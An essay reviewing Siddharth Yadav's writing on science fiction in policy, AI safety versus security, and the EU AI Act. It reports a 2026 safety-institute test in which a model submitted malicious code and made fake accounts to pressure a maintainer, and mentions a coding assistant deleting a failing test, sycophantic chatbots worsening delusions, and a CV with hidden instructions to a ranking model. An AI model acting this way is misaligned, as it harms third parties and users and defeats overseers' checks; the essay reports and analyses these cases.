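# Siddharth Yadav of the Observer Research Foundation on AI ethics and regulation

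## Who Siddharth Yadav is and how he approaches technology

Siddharth Yadav is a technology policy researcher who writes about the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), often focusing on India, the Gulf states and other developing or middle-sized powers. He is a Fellow in Technology at ORF Middle East, an affiliate of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi. His ORF Middle East staff profile, *Siddharth Yadav, Fellow, Technology*, lists a BA and an MA in history from the University of Delhi; a master's degree in the cultural studies of Asia, Africa and the Middle East from SOAS, University of London; and doctoral research at Birkbeck College, also in London. His stated subject is the "socio-cultural and philosophical implications" of AI, virtual reality, robotics and brain-computer interfaces, which link the brain directly to a machine.

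### The Observer Research Foundation and its money

The MacArthur Foundation's *Observer Research Foundation* grant page describes ORF as an independent, non-partisan think tank founded in 1990. MacArthur, a US philanthropy, also funds ORF, and in 2026 awarded it $50,000 for a policy brief on AI for inclusion and related activities. The World Economic Forum's *Observer Research Foundation (ORF)* entry lists improving governance, speeding up economic development and giving "direction to Indian foreign policy" among ORF's aims. ORF also receives some of its money from the Indian state, which it wants to influence.

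The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) publishes separate quarterly lists of its domestic and foreign contributions. In the year to March 2025, it reported about 370 million rupees (a little over US$4 million) from domestic donors and roughly 185 million from foreign donors. Reliance Industries, the Indian conglomerate with businesses in oil, retail and telecoms, gave 225 million rupees in core funding and general grants, about 40 per cent of the combined total. The Indian arm of Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, gave about 85 million for projects, and India's foreign ministry gave about 15.5 million. Google, Microsoft and Facebook together gave about 3 per cent of the total. The following year, foreign contributions rose to about 295 million rupees, nearly two-thirds of it from the Gates Foundation.

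Reliance also has people on the board. The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) lists among its trustees Jagannatha Kumar, its honorary treasurer and chief executive of the Reliance Foundation, and B. Srinivasan, a group president at Reliance Industries. Another trustee, Samir Saran, is president of both ORF and ORF Middle East.

ORF Middle East holds roundtables and publishes commentary for a policy audience. Titles on its site cover the Strait of Hormuz, critical minerals, desalination and Gulf data centres, and include "The Role of Middle Powers in the Age of AI". The donor lists cover the New Delhi foundation and do not show funding for this affiliate separately. They also do not tie any gift to a particular essay, so they are no evidence that a donor shaped what Yadav wrote. But large funders of the parent foundation have a direct interest in Saudi investment in AI and the prospects of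 Indian industry, which is a reason to read him with some care on those subjects.

### His writing on AI, 2024 to 2026

Yadav's longest early papers include two ORF issue briefs on science fiction, from January and July 2024, and a paper on the European Union's AI Act. Much of that law's difficulty comes from general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms can build into many products. The model behind a chatbot may also draft contracts, write software or sort job applications, and its developer cannot know all its uses in advance.

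His short commentaries are more numerous and include pieces on regulatory sandboxes in the United Arab Emirates (schemes that let firms test products under a regulator's supervision, with some rules relaxed), digital ties between the UAE and Africa, parallels between the AI race and the dot-com bubble, and chatbots and mental health. One, in Marathi, is about cultured meat. A March 2025 essay distinguishes AI safety from AI security, relying partly on the idea of alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test when asked to make it pass is badly aligned, even though it has followed the wording of the request.

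Yadav often writes with others. He and Mahdi Ghuloom argued for open data in the Gulf in a piece that ORF Middle East published on 20 May 2025. ORF Middle East's *Special Reports* page lists recommendations for the US AI Action Plan by Yadav and Elizabeth Heyes, dated 27 January 2026. According to ORF Middle East's *Siddharth Yadav* page, he wrote "Brave New World", a chapter dated 12 February 2026, with Anirban Sarma, Sauradeep Bag, Anulekha Nandi and Prateek Tripathi. ORF America's *ORF Middle East* page lists two more joint commentaries from 2026, one with Khush Advani on semiconductor supply and one with Kabir Taneja on the Houthis' attempts to use AI models.

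Yadav also co-wrote "Perplexing Agents: Redefining the Boundaries of Online Agency" for ORF Middle East with Ambika Sondhi, an independent researcher. It starts with an August 2025 dispute in which the web security firm Cloudflare accused the AI company Perplexity of collecting data from sites that forbid automated collection. Perplexity replied that an AI agent fetching a page for a user should count as that user. Yadav and Sondhi accept that both sides have reasonable arguments, but they hold that agents that disguise themselves push the costs onto website owners, especially small ones. They want governments to keep registers of sites that opt out, require compliance reports from AI companies, and penalise firms whose agents evade a block.

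In 2026 Yadav's own work shifted towards who controls and supplies AI. He was the sole author of "After Project Glasswing" (11 May), on access to restricted AI models, and of two book-style chapters for ORF Middle East. *Technology Sovereignty After Conflict* covers states that depend on foreign AI vendors, and a mid-year survey covers the concentration of AI research, chips and investment in a few countries. The survey includes a disclosure that he used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash for the preliminary literature review.

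### Science fiction as a policy tool

*Science Fiction as the Blueprint*, a January 2024 brief, is the best guide to how Yadav, a historian of culture, came to write about regulation. In it, Yadav (2024) argued that governments should use science fiction deliberately when they make policy for new technology. Officials have to discuss systems that keep changing as they discuss them, and they already borrow images from novels and films, so he would rather they did so knowingly. Stories can serve as "conceptual sandboxes", in which readers see a technology in everyday use, and who might gain or suffer from it, before anyone has built it. He says explicitly that the genre's purpose is to explore possible futures and not to predict them.

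Yadav opens with the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics. The discussion began with *Frankenstein*, Karel Čapek, the Czech writer who introduced the word "robot", and Isaac Asimov's three laws, the fictional rules that require robots to protect and obey people. Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a specific legal status for robots in the long run, and it recommended reading Asimov's laws as directed at designers, producers and operators. Yadav thinks the members confused robots with AI and seem to have assumed that such machines might become sentient. He noted that nobody had built a sentient machine in the six years since the resolution.

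Most of the brief describes how fiction and engineering have influenced each other. Yadav says some stories helped start whole industries. Simon Lake credited Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea* with his decision to build submarines, and Robert Goddard, who launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, said he had dedicated his life to spaceflight after reading H. G. Wells. More often, fiction extends a technology that already exists. Martin Cooper of Motorola credited the *Star Trek* communicator for the flip phone, and a former Google director traced Google Earth to *Snow Crash*, Neal Stephenson's 1992 novel about a virtual world called the Metaverse. According to a scientist at his company, Mark Zuckerberg at one point required product managers to read the novel.

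These examples show that engineers read science fiction and that some took ideas from it, but they are weaker evidence that fiction gives good guidance. Yadav calls Lake's *Argonaut* of 1898 the first operating submarine, but the Confederate submarine *H. L. Hunley* sank a warship in 1864, several years before Verne's novel appeared. The Metaverse is also weak evidence. By Yadav's figures, Meta's shares had fallen 70 per cent by October 2022, partly over doubts about Zuckerberg's strategy, and they recovered after the company turned to AI. Stephenson's design was detailed and attractive, but it did not show that people would want to live in it. The examples also suffer from selection bias, because inventors remember the book that inspired them and nobody counts the books that inspired a failure or nothing at all.

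Yadav connects engineering to policy through "science fiction prototyping", a method he takes from the technology researcher Brian D. Johnson. The writer imagines a technology as finished and in everyday use, places it in a believable society, and works out the consequences. To judge the result, Yadav borrows three variables from David A. Kirby, a scholar of science and film: whether the technology looks necessary, harmless, and viable. He proposes that bodies such as UNESCO and the World Economic Forum base ethical guidelines on these variables.

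This is the weakest part of the argument. Kirby's variables describe how film-makers present an imaginary device, and Yadav reports that film-makers and their science consultants use such scenes to make audiences want a technology and to raise money for it. A film that does this well makes its device look harmless, so it may be worse than no film for a regulator who needs to find out whether the device is harmless. To connect film to regulation, Yadav relies on a 2023 study in which 20 AI researchers said that science fiction helped them think through matters such as the privacy risks of facial recognition. Twenty people's accounts of their own reading are a weak basis for international guidelines, though they make it plausible that reading science fiction is useful inside a laboratory.

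His best example is *Folding Beijing*, a story about work by the Chinese author and economist Hao Jingfang. In it, the city rations time on its surface among three classes, and the largest and poorest class, made up of sanitation workers, vendors and labourers, gets the least. The authorities have chosen not to automate these people's jobs, so that they have employment and some sort of meaning. The investor Kai-Fu Lee has used the story to warn about automation in labour-intensive economies. It can lead an official to ask whether a government that preserves work for its own sake is protecting people or containing them. A table of job losses leaves out that question, though the story does not forecast how many jobs will go or when.

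Yadav recommends science fiction in school science courses, grants for start-ups that use prototyping, and national task forces in which novelists and policy experts think through the long-term effects of a decision. He also suggests that the G20 and the United Nations could test draft policies in the same way.

### Whether vivid stories mislead

The obvious objection is that a good story distorts people's sense of which risks are likely. People judge an event more probable when they can easily call an example to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Because plots need conflict and a crisis, fiction makes some risks easier to imagine than others. Skynet, the military AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, is easier to picture than a lending model that turns down the wrong applicants without anyone noticing, or a coding assistant that deletes a test. A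 legislature that took its list of dangers from films would probably spend too much time on AI rebellion and too little on mundane alignment failures.

Yadav concedes that scientists often see the genre as "skewing public expectations", but replies that it was never meant to predict. This defends novelists better than it defends their readers. His first example, the European Parliament, is also the best evidence for the scientists' complaint. By his own account, the Parliament wrote speculation about sentient machines into a request for legislation, although it could have treated the novels as thought experiments.

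The objection has limits, since a vivid risk can also be real. Yadav observes that Skynet contributed to campaigns for rules on autonomous weapons, a subject that matters even without a machine uprising. In 2024 he judged the idea of a global AI uprising as speculative as it had been in the 1980s. In a 2026 commentary that ORF America lists under his name alone, he wrote about a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of two OpenAI models. He warned that the means to mount autonomous attacks were spreading. The hack was far from a Skynet scenario, but a reader who had dismissed every story about machines acting on their own would have been badly prepared for it.

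Much therefore depends on who picks the stories and how they use them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Connecting Science Fiction to Science Policy* makes a similar case for fiction and praises Octavia Butler's *Parable of the Sower* for predictions about 2020s America that were startlingly accurate in some ways. But officials have to choose stories without the thirty years of hindsight that make Butler's novel easy to pick out. Yadav titles one recommendation "Enacting Evidence-Based Policy Informed by Fiction", yet he offers no procedure for choosing among stories or comparing a scenario with data. The nearest thing to a safeguard in the brief is *Stories from Tomorrow*, a 2023 publication by the UK defence ministry and its science laboratory, which combined fiction with extensive research and interviews with researchers.

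Stories also reflect the politics of the place that produced them. Yadav (2024), in *Real Politics, Imagined Futures*, the July brief, traced how science fiction mirrored and absorbed the geopolitics of the atomic age, the space race and the digital revolution. The January brief had already applied the point to India. Cyberpunk, a genre about corporate-run cities and technologically altered bodies, came mainly from the West and above all from Silicon Valley, while Indian science fiction at the turn of the century explored the tension between the need to industrialise and the fear of a new cultural colonialism. Yadav proposes bringing Indian authors and film-makers together with government agencies, so that the public debates technology in terms that are not all imported. This would widen the range of futures that officials consider, but it would also give the state a role in commissioning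 the stories, a risk he does not discuss.

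## AI safety against AI security

Yadav published "AI safety on the chopping block: How US-China rivalry is redefining regulation" on 17 March 2025, five weeks after governments and AI companies met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. ORF Middle East republished the essay. He argues that the race between the United States and China is leading governments to focus on protecting AI systems from attackers, at the expense of rules about the harm the systems themselves cause.

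### How Yadav separates the two

Yadav distinguishes AI safety from AI security by where a risk comes from and whether anyone intends the harm. Safety covers unintended harm from inside a system, such as biased training data or output that does not match the intended use. A recruitment model that ranks women lower because it learned from a company's past hiring has a safety problem. Security means protecting AI systems, and whatever depends on them, from outsiders who would exploit or misuse them. An applicant who hides instructions in a CV so that the same model ranks it first exploits a security weakness.

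Yadav writes that governments would ideally pursue both safety and security. He expects governments under pressure to favour security because it is faster. They can enforce existing cybersecurity and data protection laws, while safety rules can take years of consultation. His example is the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which came into force in August 2024.

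This explanation is weaker than it seems. Existing law also covers some safety problems. For example, an employer can be liable for discriminatory hiring even if software ranked the candidates. New safety laws can also pass quickly if they are narrow. California's SB 53, which covers the largest AI developers, went from introduction to signature in about nine months of 2025, although legislators had already debated a stricter bill the year before. Speed also does not explain why a government would cut back safety work it had already begun, as Yadav describes in Britain and the United States.

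### The evidence of early 2025

At the Paris summit, US Vice President J.D. Vance said that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and the United Kingdom then declined to sign the summit's declaration. Days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute would not be "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". President Donald Trump had already replaced Joe Biden's AI policy with an order to promote American dominance in AI, and Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US AI Safety Institute, had left.

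Yadav regards the EU as undecided. The first obligations under its AI Act took effect in February 2025, but European leaders used the summit to promise more investment and lighter burdens on developers. He also reports that some ethicists who helped draft the EU's ethical guidelines dismissed the law as "ethics-washing", meant to calm the public and speed up adoption.

Vance's speech and Kyle's remark are good evidence of a change in priorities. The refusal to sign the non-binding declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI is weaker evidence. The British government complained that the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. A government could refuse to sign for those reasons and still care about safety. China did sign, which is awkward for an essay about US-China rivalry. Yadav's evidence hardly covers China as a regulator,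 and presents it mainly as the home of the AI company DeepSeek and the target of American export controls.

### Trade, jobs, emissions and pledges

Yadav expects security to become a trade barrier. He points to Western calls to ban DeepSeek's R1 model, even though it costs much less than Western models and users can run it on their own machines without sending data across a border. He is right about the downloaded model, but DeepSeek's app sends conversations to servers in China, and a government can have honest reasons for keeping it off official devices. India's finance ministry asked its staff to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, according to a news report cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), an essay by a law professor at Peking University. Because that advice covers both American and Chinese products, it does not appear to favour either country's firms.

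He also warns that governments in a race will neglect workers. He cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review prepared for the Paris summit, for the estimate that general-purpose AI could affect 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 per cent in emerging markets. These figures come from a January 2024 International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, *Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, which measured exposure, meaning how far the tasks in a job overlap with what AI can do. The IMF's economists expected about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies to benefit as workers became more productive, while demand for labour might fall in the other half. Yadav writes only that AI can "impact" these jobs, but he puts the figures straight after a sentence about inevitable displacement, so a hurried reader could mistake 60 per cent for a forecast of job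 losses.

His complaint that American leaders ignore displacement fits Vance's speech better than it fits the administration's later AI plan. One contributor to CSIS's *Unpacking the Trump Administration's Plan to Win the AI Race*, a collection of reactions from a Washington think tank, noted that the plan acknowledged the problem.

The Microsoft figure comes from the company's 2024 environmental report. Microsoft promised in 2020 to become carbon-negative by 2030. In the year to June 2023, its total emissions were 29.1 per cent above the 2020 baseline, which Yadav rounds to 30. Emissions from its own operations and purchased energy fell by 6.3 per cent, while those from its suppliers and customers rose by 30.9 per cent, mainly because of new data centres and their hardware. Yadav attributes the growth to AI, which probably accounts for part of it, but those data centres also run ordinary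 cloud services, and ChatGPT had been public for only seven months when the period ended.

A larger problem with using either figure here is that neither job losses nor emissions fall under safety as Yadav defines it. A government could therefore put safety first and still neglect both.

Yadav's argument about international promises is stronger. He doubts that memoranda and non-binding agreements, which he calls "pinky-promises", can withstand the pressure to invest. Abiri similarly found that the only binding commitment in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI safety summit in 2023, was to meet again. In a domestic example from September 2026, Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The journalist Garance Burke noted in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by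 ABC News, that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

### An attack from inside a model

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute described the episode that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and says no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, even though the model often said such an attack would be harmful when asked separately.

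By Yadav's definitions this was a safety failure, because the harmful conduct came from the system itself and no outsider had broken into the model or tricked it. For the maintainer it was a security incident, because malicious code had arrived from a stranger. Yadav's definition of security does not quite cover the maintainer, since it concerns the protection of AI systems and the things that depend on them, and the project was only a target.

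In ordinary language, the attack was a problem of both safety and security, and the response has to address both. Isolating a test from the internet and checking submitted code are security measures, and they work whatever the cause of the attack. They leave open why the model attacked and whether a later version would do so in a setting with fewer barriers. A government that funded only security would be better at stopping such attacks than at reducing how often models attempt them.

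The International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks differently from Yadav. Its three classes are malicious use, in which people use AI for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons; malfunctions, including unreliability, bias and loss of control; and systemic risks, such as disruption of labour markets and damage to the environment. The Mythos episode belongs with the malfunctions, even though the result looked like malicious use. Jobs and emissions, which Yadav struggles to fit into his scheme, fall naturally under systemic risks. His scheme does, however, cover attacks on AI systems themselves, such as the theft of a model, for which the report has no separate class.

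### The two institutes since the essay

The British institute changed less than its new name suggested. It launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025, and its investigation of the Mythos incident was a study of misalignment. Kyle did rule out work on bias and discrimination. Yadav put both bias and misalignment under safety, but the British government dropped bias and kept misalignment, probably because a model that evades its operators' control, unlike a biased one, looks like a national security problem.

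The American institute has fared much worse. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to ABC News, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The administration hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, the next one resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. It has also stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular models, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

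In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings. Others think being closer to Trump could bring it more prominence and money. This record supports Yadav's claim that safety lost ground in Washington, but it is hard to call it a victory for security, because a small testing body with no permanent head is also badly placed to assess cyberattacks and bioweapons.

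### American rules in 2026

The administration eventually adopted a form of oversight close to the one Yadav had predicted. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). The annotated text in CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes vetting for national security risks, and contributors to *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, a collection by deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, concentrated on cybersecurity. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) highlights a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

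Security came first, as Yadav expected, but officials had to design a new testing process rather than quickly enforce existing law, and they kept the process secret. Forlini (2026) reported in August that only companies that chose to take part would see the details. The White House finalised the framework that month but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

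At the state level, California and New York have passed safety laws by almost any definition, although Yadav placed the United States firmly in the security camp. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers in California to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It gives them 72 hours to report such an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Both laws, however, depend mainly on disclosure and leave developers to write their own frameworks.

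The federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI. Trump's order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold funding from states that enforce them. Bateman and Leicht (2025), in *The Most Likely Outcomes of Trump's Order Targeting State AI Laws*, expected the order to draw more attention to Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a bipartisan House draft proposed to suspend state laws for three years, and that a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A later Senate draft also proposed to override state laws, but Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described two strong safety provisions in it: a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to stop the release of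 an unsafe model. After the November elections, Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, also wanted national standards.

Trump's statements on AI varied considerably in the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Two weeks later the White House announced an executive order and an accord with industry. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the director of national intelligence would lead it. In early November Trump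 said he did not mind guardrails, so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

### Whether rivalry is the cause

Trump's condition about China reflects what Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each month gained is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so a state should win first and regulate later. He finds it throughout American politics. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on the AI race in 2025, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. OpenAI offered the government voluntary cooperation on national security in exchange for relief from the 781 AI bills it counted as proposed in US states that year. Google asked for federal law to override state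 rules on frontier models.

Abiri then tests three assumptions behind the bargain. The first is that a lead will last, but the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. The second is that regulation slows companies down a lot, but 67 per cent of participants in a US government pilot found that a risk management framework streamlined their work. The third is that speed makes a country safer overall, but he thinks weak oversight spreads the means for disinformation and biological attacks to everyone. If he is right, a government that gives up safety for security will end up with less of both. His evidence against the second assumption is the weakest, because the effects of a voluntary framework are a poor guide to those of a rule that could delay a frontier model for months.

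His quotations show that rivalry is a popular argument against regulation. It is harder to show that rivalry causes weak regulation, because AI companies would want fewer obligations even if China had no AI industry. Abiri himself thinks the doctrine survives because it suits companies and politicians. Barry (2026), in the student newspaper column *Trump's AI executive order is about 'wokeness,' not national security*, argued that the December 2025 order invoked a race with adversaries but Trump's policy on chip exports to China was inconsistent with that reasoning. The closest example of a direct effect is an earlier AI order that Trump halted over concerns about China. But critics summarised in Improve the News' *Trump Halts AI Executive Order Over China Concerns* (2026) blamed overnight lobbying by technology executives and advisers, and Trump later signed the June order.

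The largest gap in Yadav's essay is China's own record, which offers mixed evidence on whether regulation holds a country back in the AI race. Abiri notes that Beijing dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI, apparently to help domestic firms, but kept security assessments and the duty to register algorithms. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan (2026) considers China's rules the most extensive in the world. They include mandatory registration and testing of models, labels on AI-generated content and strict rules for companion chatbots, and he judges that they did not dramatically slow innovation. In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026) also observes that Chinese AI companies took off after Beijing had regulated them. This does not prove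 that the rules helped, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that regulating AI means losing the race. Many of the early rules, however, were meant to control what people read online, which is not safety in Yadav's sense.

The US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. Sheehan proposes that the dialogue aim for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other did. The two would also exchange methods for detecting dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. He would share a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, even with an adversary. He would refuse to trade safety measures for looser chip controls, because he thinks a government that treats safety as a concession will implement it badly.

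Sheehan admits that the plan may not be enough. It does offer a way rivalry could support safety, since neither government wants a model that its own operators cannot control. But it also requires each side to act regardless of the other, and Trump's November remark made American guardrails depend on China's position in the race.

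## The EU AI Act and the case of chatbots

Yadav places the European Union between safety and security, with a demanding AI law in force and leaders who want to lighten it. Four months after that essay, Yadav (2025) examined the law itself in *The Context and Future of the European Union A.I. Act 2024*. He welcomed the AI Act as the first binding framework of its kind but argued that its categories match actual harms poorly. In September 2025 he made a similar criticism of the Act's light regulation of chatbots, which some users had come to treat as conscious companions.

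Yadav begins with 25 years of EU digital law, which at first dealt with harm after it had happened. Under the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, a company that hosted other people's material had to remove illegal content once it knew about it, and governments could not order it to monitor everything in advance. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 moved the duty earlier by making firms build data protection into a service from the start. A 2019 copyright directive required platforms to seek permission from rights holders before users' uploads went public. The Digital Services Act of 2022 made the largest platforms assess and manage the risks of their services, though it still imposed no general duty to monitor. Yadav treats the AI Act as the next step towards precaution.

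### Four tiers and a separate regime for models

The Act regulates AI by risk, with stricter rules for uses that are likely to cause more harm. It bans some practices, including social scoring, which ranks people by their behaviour or character and treats them worse as a result. High-risk uses are legal but carry heavy duties, such as risk management and human oversight. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. Chatbots belong to the limited-risk tier, where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Spam filters are in the lowest tier and face no new obligations.

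Yadav misstates the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. He writes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the individual arithmetic steps of training) may count as "high-risk". Under Article 51 of the Act, regulators presume that such a model has "high impact capabilities", which makes it a general-purpose model with "systemic risk".

The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its purpose, so a CV sorter is high-risk whether its model is large or small. Systemic-risk status depends on what a model can do, with training compute as a rough proxy. The developer of a model with that status must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A popular chatbot can therefore have light obligations as a product while the model behind it falls under the Act's strictest rules for models. Yadav does not mention this in his later complaint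 about chatbots.

### What Yadav thinks is wrong with the categories

Yadav objects mainly to the Act's blanket categories. Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, covers whole fields such as education and employment. It also includes systems meant to influence how people vote, but gives no examples of how a system might do so. The recommender systems that choose what people see on social media are in the lowest tier, although researchers have linked them to political polarisation. To explain this, Yadav draws on the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who argue that the Act treats harm as the result of distinct events, whereas harm can build up without any one event being serious enough to count.

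Veale and Borgesius criticised the Commission's first draft in 2021. Recital 29 of the final Act, part of the preamble that guides interpretation, covers "harms that may be accumulated over time". The Commission's February 2025 guidelines also list cumulative effects among the factors that make a harm significant. Both passages concern only the bans on manipulation and exploitation, so the criticism may still hold for the rest of the Act. The regulatory gap for recommender systems is also smaller than Yadav suggests, because the Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their recommenders pose to elections.

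Yadav is least convincing on brain-computer interfaces. He reads the ban on subliminal manipulation as classing these interfaces and virtual reality as unacceptable risks, and he warns against a "premature prohibition" of technology that could restore movement or sight. But the Act bans neither technology. The prohibition applies only when an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, materially distorts someone's behaviour, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

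Recital 29 mentions brain interfaces and virtual reality only as things that could make such manipulation easier. It also exempts lawful medical treatment, including physical rehabilitation, which is the use Yadav most wants to protect. In guidelines published five months before his paper, the Commission says that the ban does not target brain interfaces in general. Its example of a banned use is a game headset that secretly trains players' brains to reveal bank details. The example is as speculative as Yadav complains, but a rule against such a headset hardly hinders a company that makes visual implants.

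The complaint is also in some tension with his brief on science fiction, which urged officials to think through technologies before anyone had built them. A legislator who followed that advice might well have written Recital 29. Yadav could fairly reply that imagining a harm is different from legislating against it, but he would then need a test for when an imagined harm justifies a rule. He asks the EU to develop "evidence-based methodologies" for this but does not propose one.

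His third criticism is that the Act applies uneven standards. Experts decide which risks the public should accept, and critics thought the group that wrote the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines had too many members from industry. The Act also anticipates manipulation through brain interfaces while exempting military and national security systems that already exist. In 2022 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee asked unsuccessfully for those exemptions to be removed. They are inconsistent if the Act aims to protect fundamental rights, but they partly reflect the limits of EU power, because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states. Yadav also repeats the charge of "ethics washing", which comes from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group. Metzinger made it about the guidelines in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the Act.

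### What the digital omnibus changed

Yadav was right to worry about implementation. A company that follows the EU's harmonised technical standards can presume it complies with the matching parts of the Act. Without those standards, it has to work out compliance for itself. In July 2025 Yadav reported that the standards would probably be a year late. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, shows that the standards bodies had already missed a deadline in April 2025 and missed another that August. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

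The EU responded by postponing the rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers split off the AI part and fast-tracked it so that it would take effect before the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. It became law in July 2026. The duties for Annex III uses, such as recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the AI part took effect.

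The omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. This is the kind of prohibition Yadav had asked for, because it responds to a harm people were already suffering. It also shows that the categories are less rigid than he feared, although changing them took a new law.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers most of the changes cosmetic. She argues that the Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the changes only give the EU more time. Yadav's complaints about vague definitions also remain mostly unresolved, because delay helps companies that are waiting for a standard but does not clarify what counts as harm.

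The omnibus did not postpone the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI. Mayer Brown (2026) lists it among the transparency rules that still apply from 2 August 2026. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* briefing confirms that the duty covers AI companions as well as customer service bots. For more than a year, a new companion app in Europe will have to disclose that it is an AI, while a CV sorter will not yet have to meet any of the Act's high-risk requirements.

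### Chatbots as a mental health risk

Yadav is the sole author of *Electric Delusions*, a short Observer Research Foundation commentary dated 24 September 2025 on the foundation's *Recent Updates* page. *Electric Delusions* concerns users with existing mental health conditions whose delusions grew worse as they talked to a chatbot. Some ended up in institutions and some died. Yadav dates these cases from "the release of ChatGPT 4o in Spring 2025", but OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. He may have been thinking of an April 2025 update, which OpenAI withdrew within days because it had made the model too flattering. That update would have supported his argument, because it showed that a chatbot's behaviour can change suddenly while its name stays the same.

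Yadav names three causes: design, marketing and guardrails. On design, he follows Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who coined the term "seemingly conscious AI" for systems that show the outward signs of consciousness, whether or not they are conscious. Yadav lists eight such features, including an empathetic personality, memory, a sense of self and claims of subjective experience. He writes as though these systems already existed. Suleyman's essay of August 2025 said developers could build them within two or three years, though chatbots already had several of the features.

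Yadav accuses developers of playing down their models' limits in their marketing while encouraging talk of superintelligence. Models have since become so capable at mathematics and programming that such talk is harder to dismiss as hype, but skill at mathematics is no evidence that a chatbot cares about the person using it. Yadav also argues that guardrails weaken as a conversation grows longer, a problem OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025.

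He then faults the AI Act for placing its lightest restrictions on conversational systems. This is nearly right as a description of the default, since a companion app does not become high-risk just because people grow attached to it. But the ban on harmful manipulation applies in every tier. The European Commission's examples include a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, possibly leading to suicidal behaviour, and a well-being chatbot that pushes users into dangerous exercise. The ban applies even if the provider did not intend the harm, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

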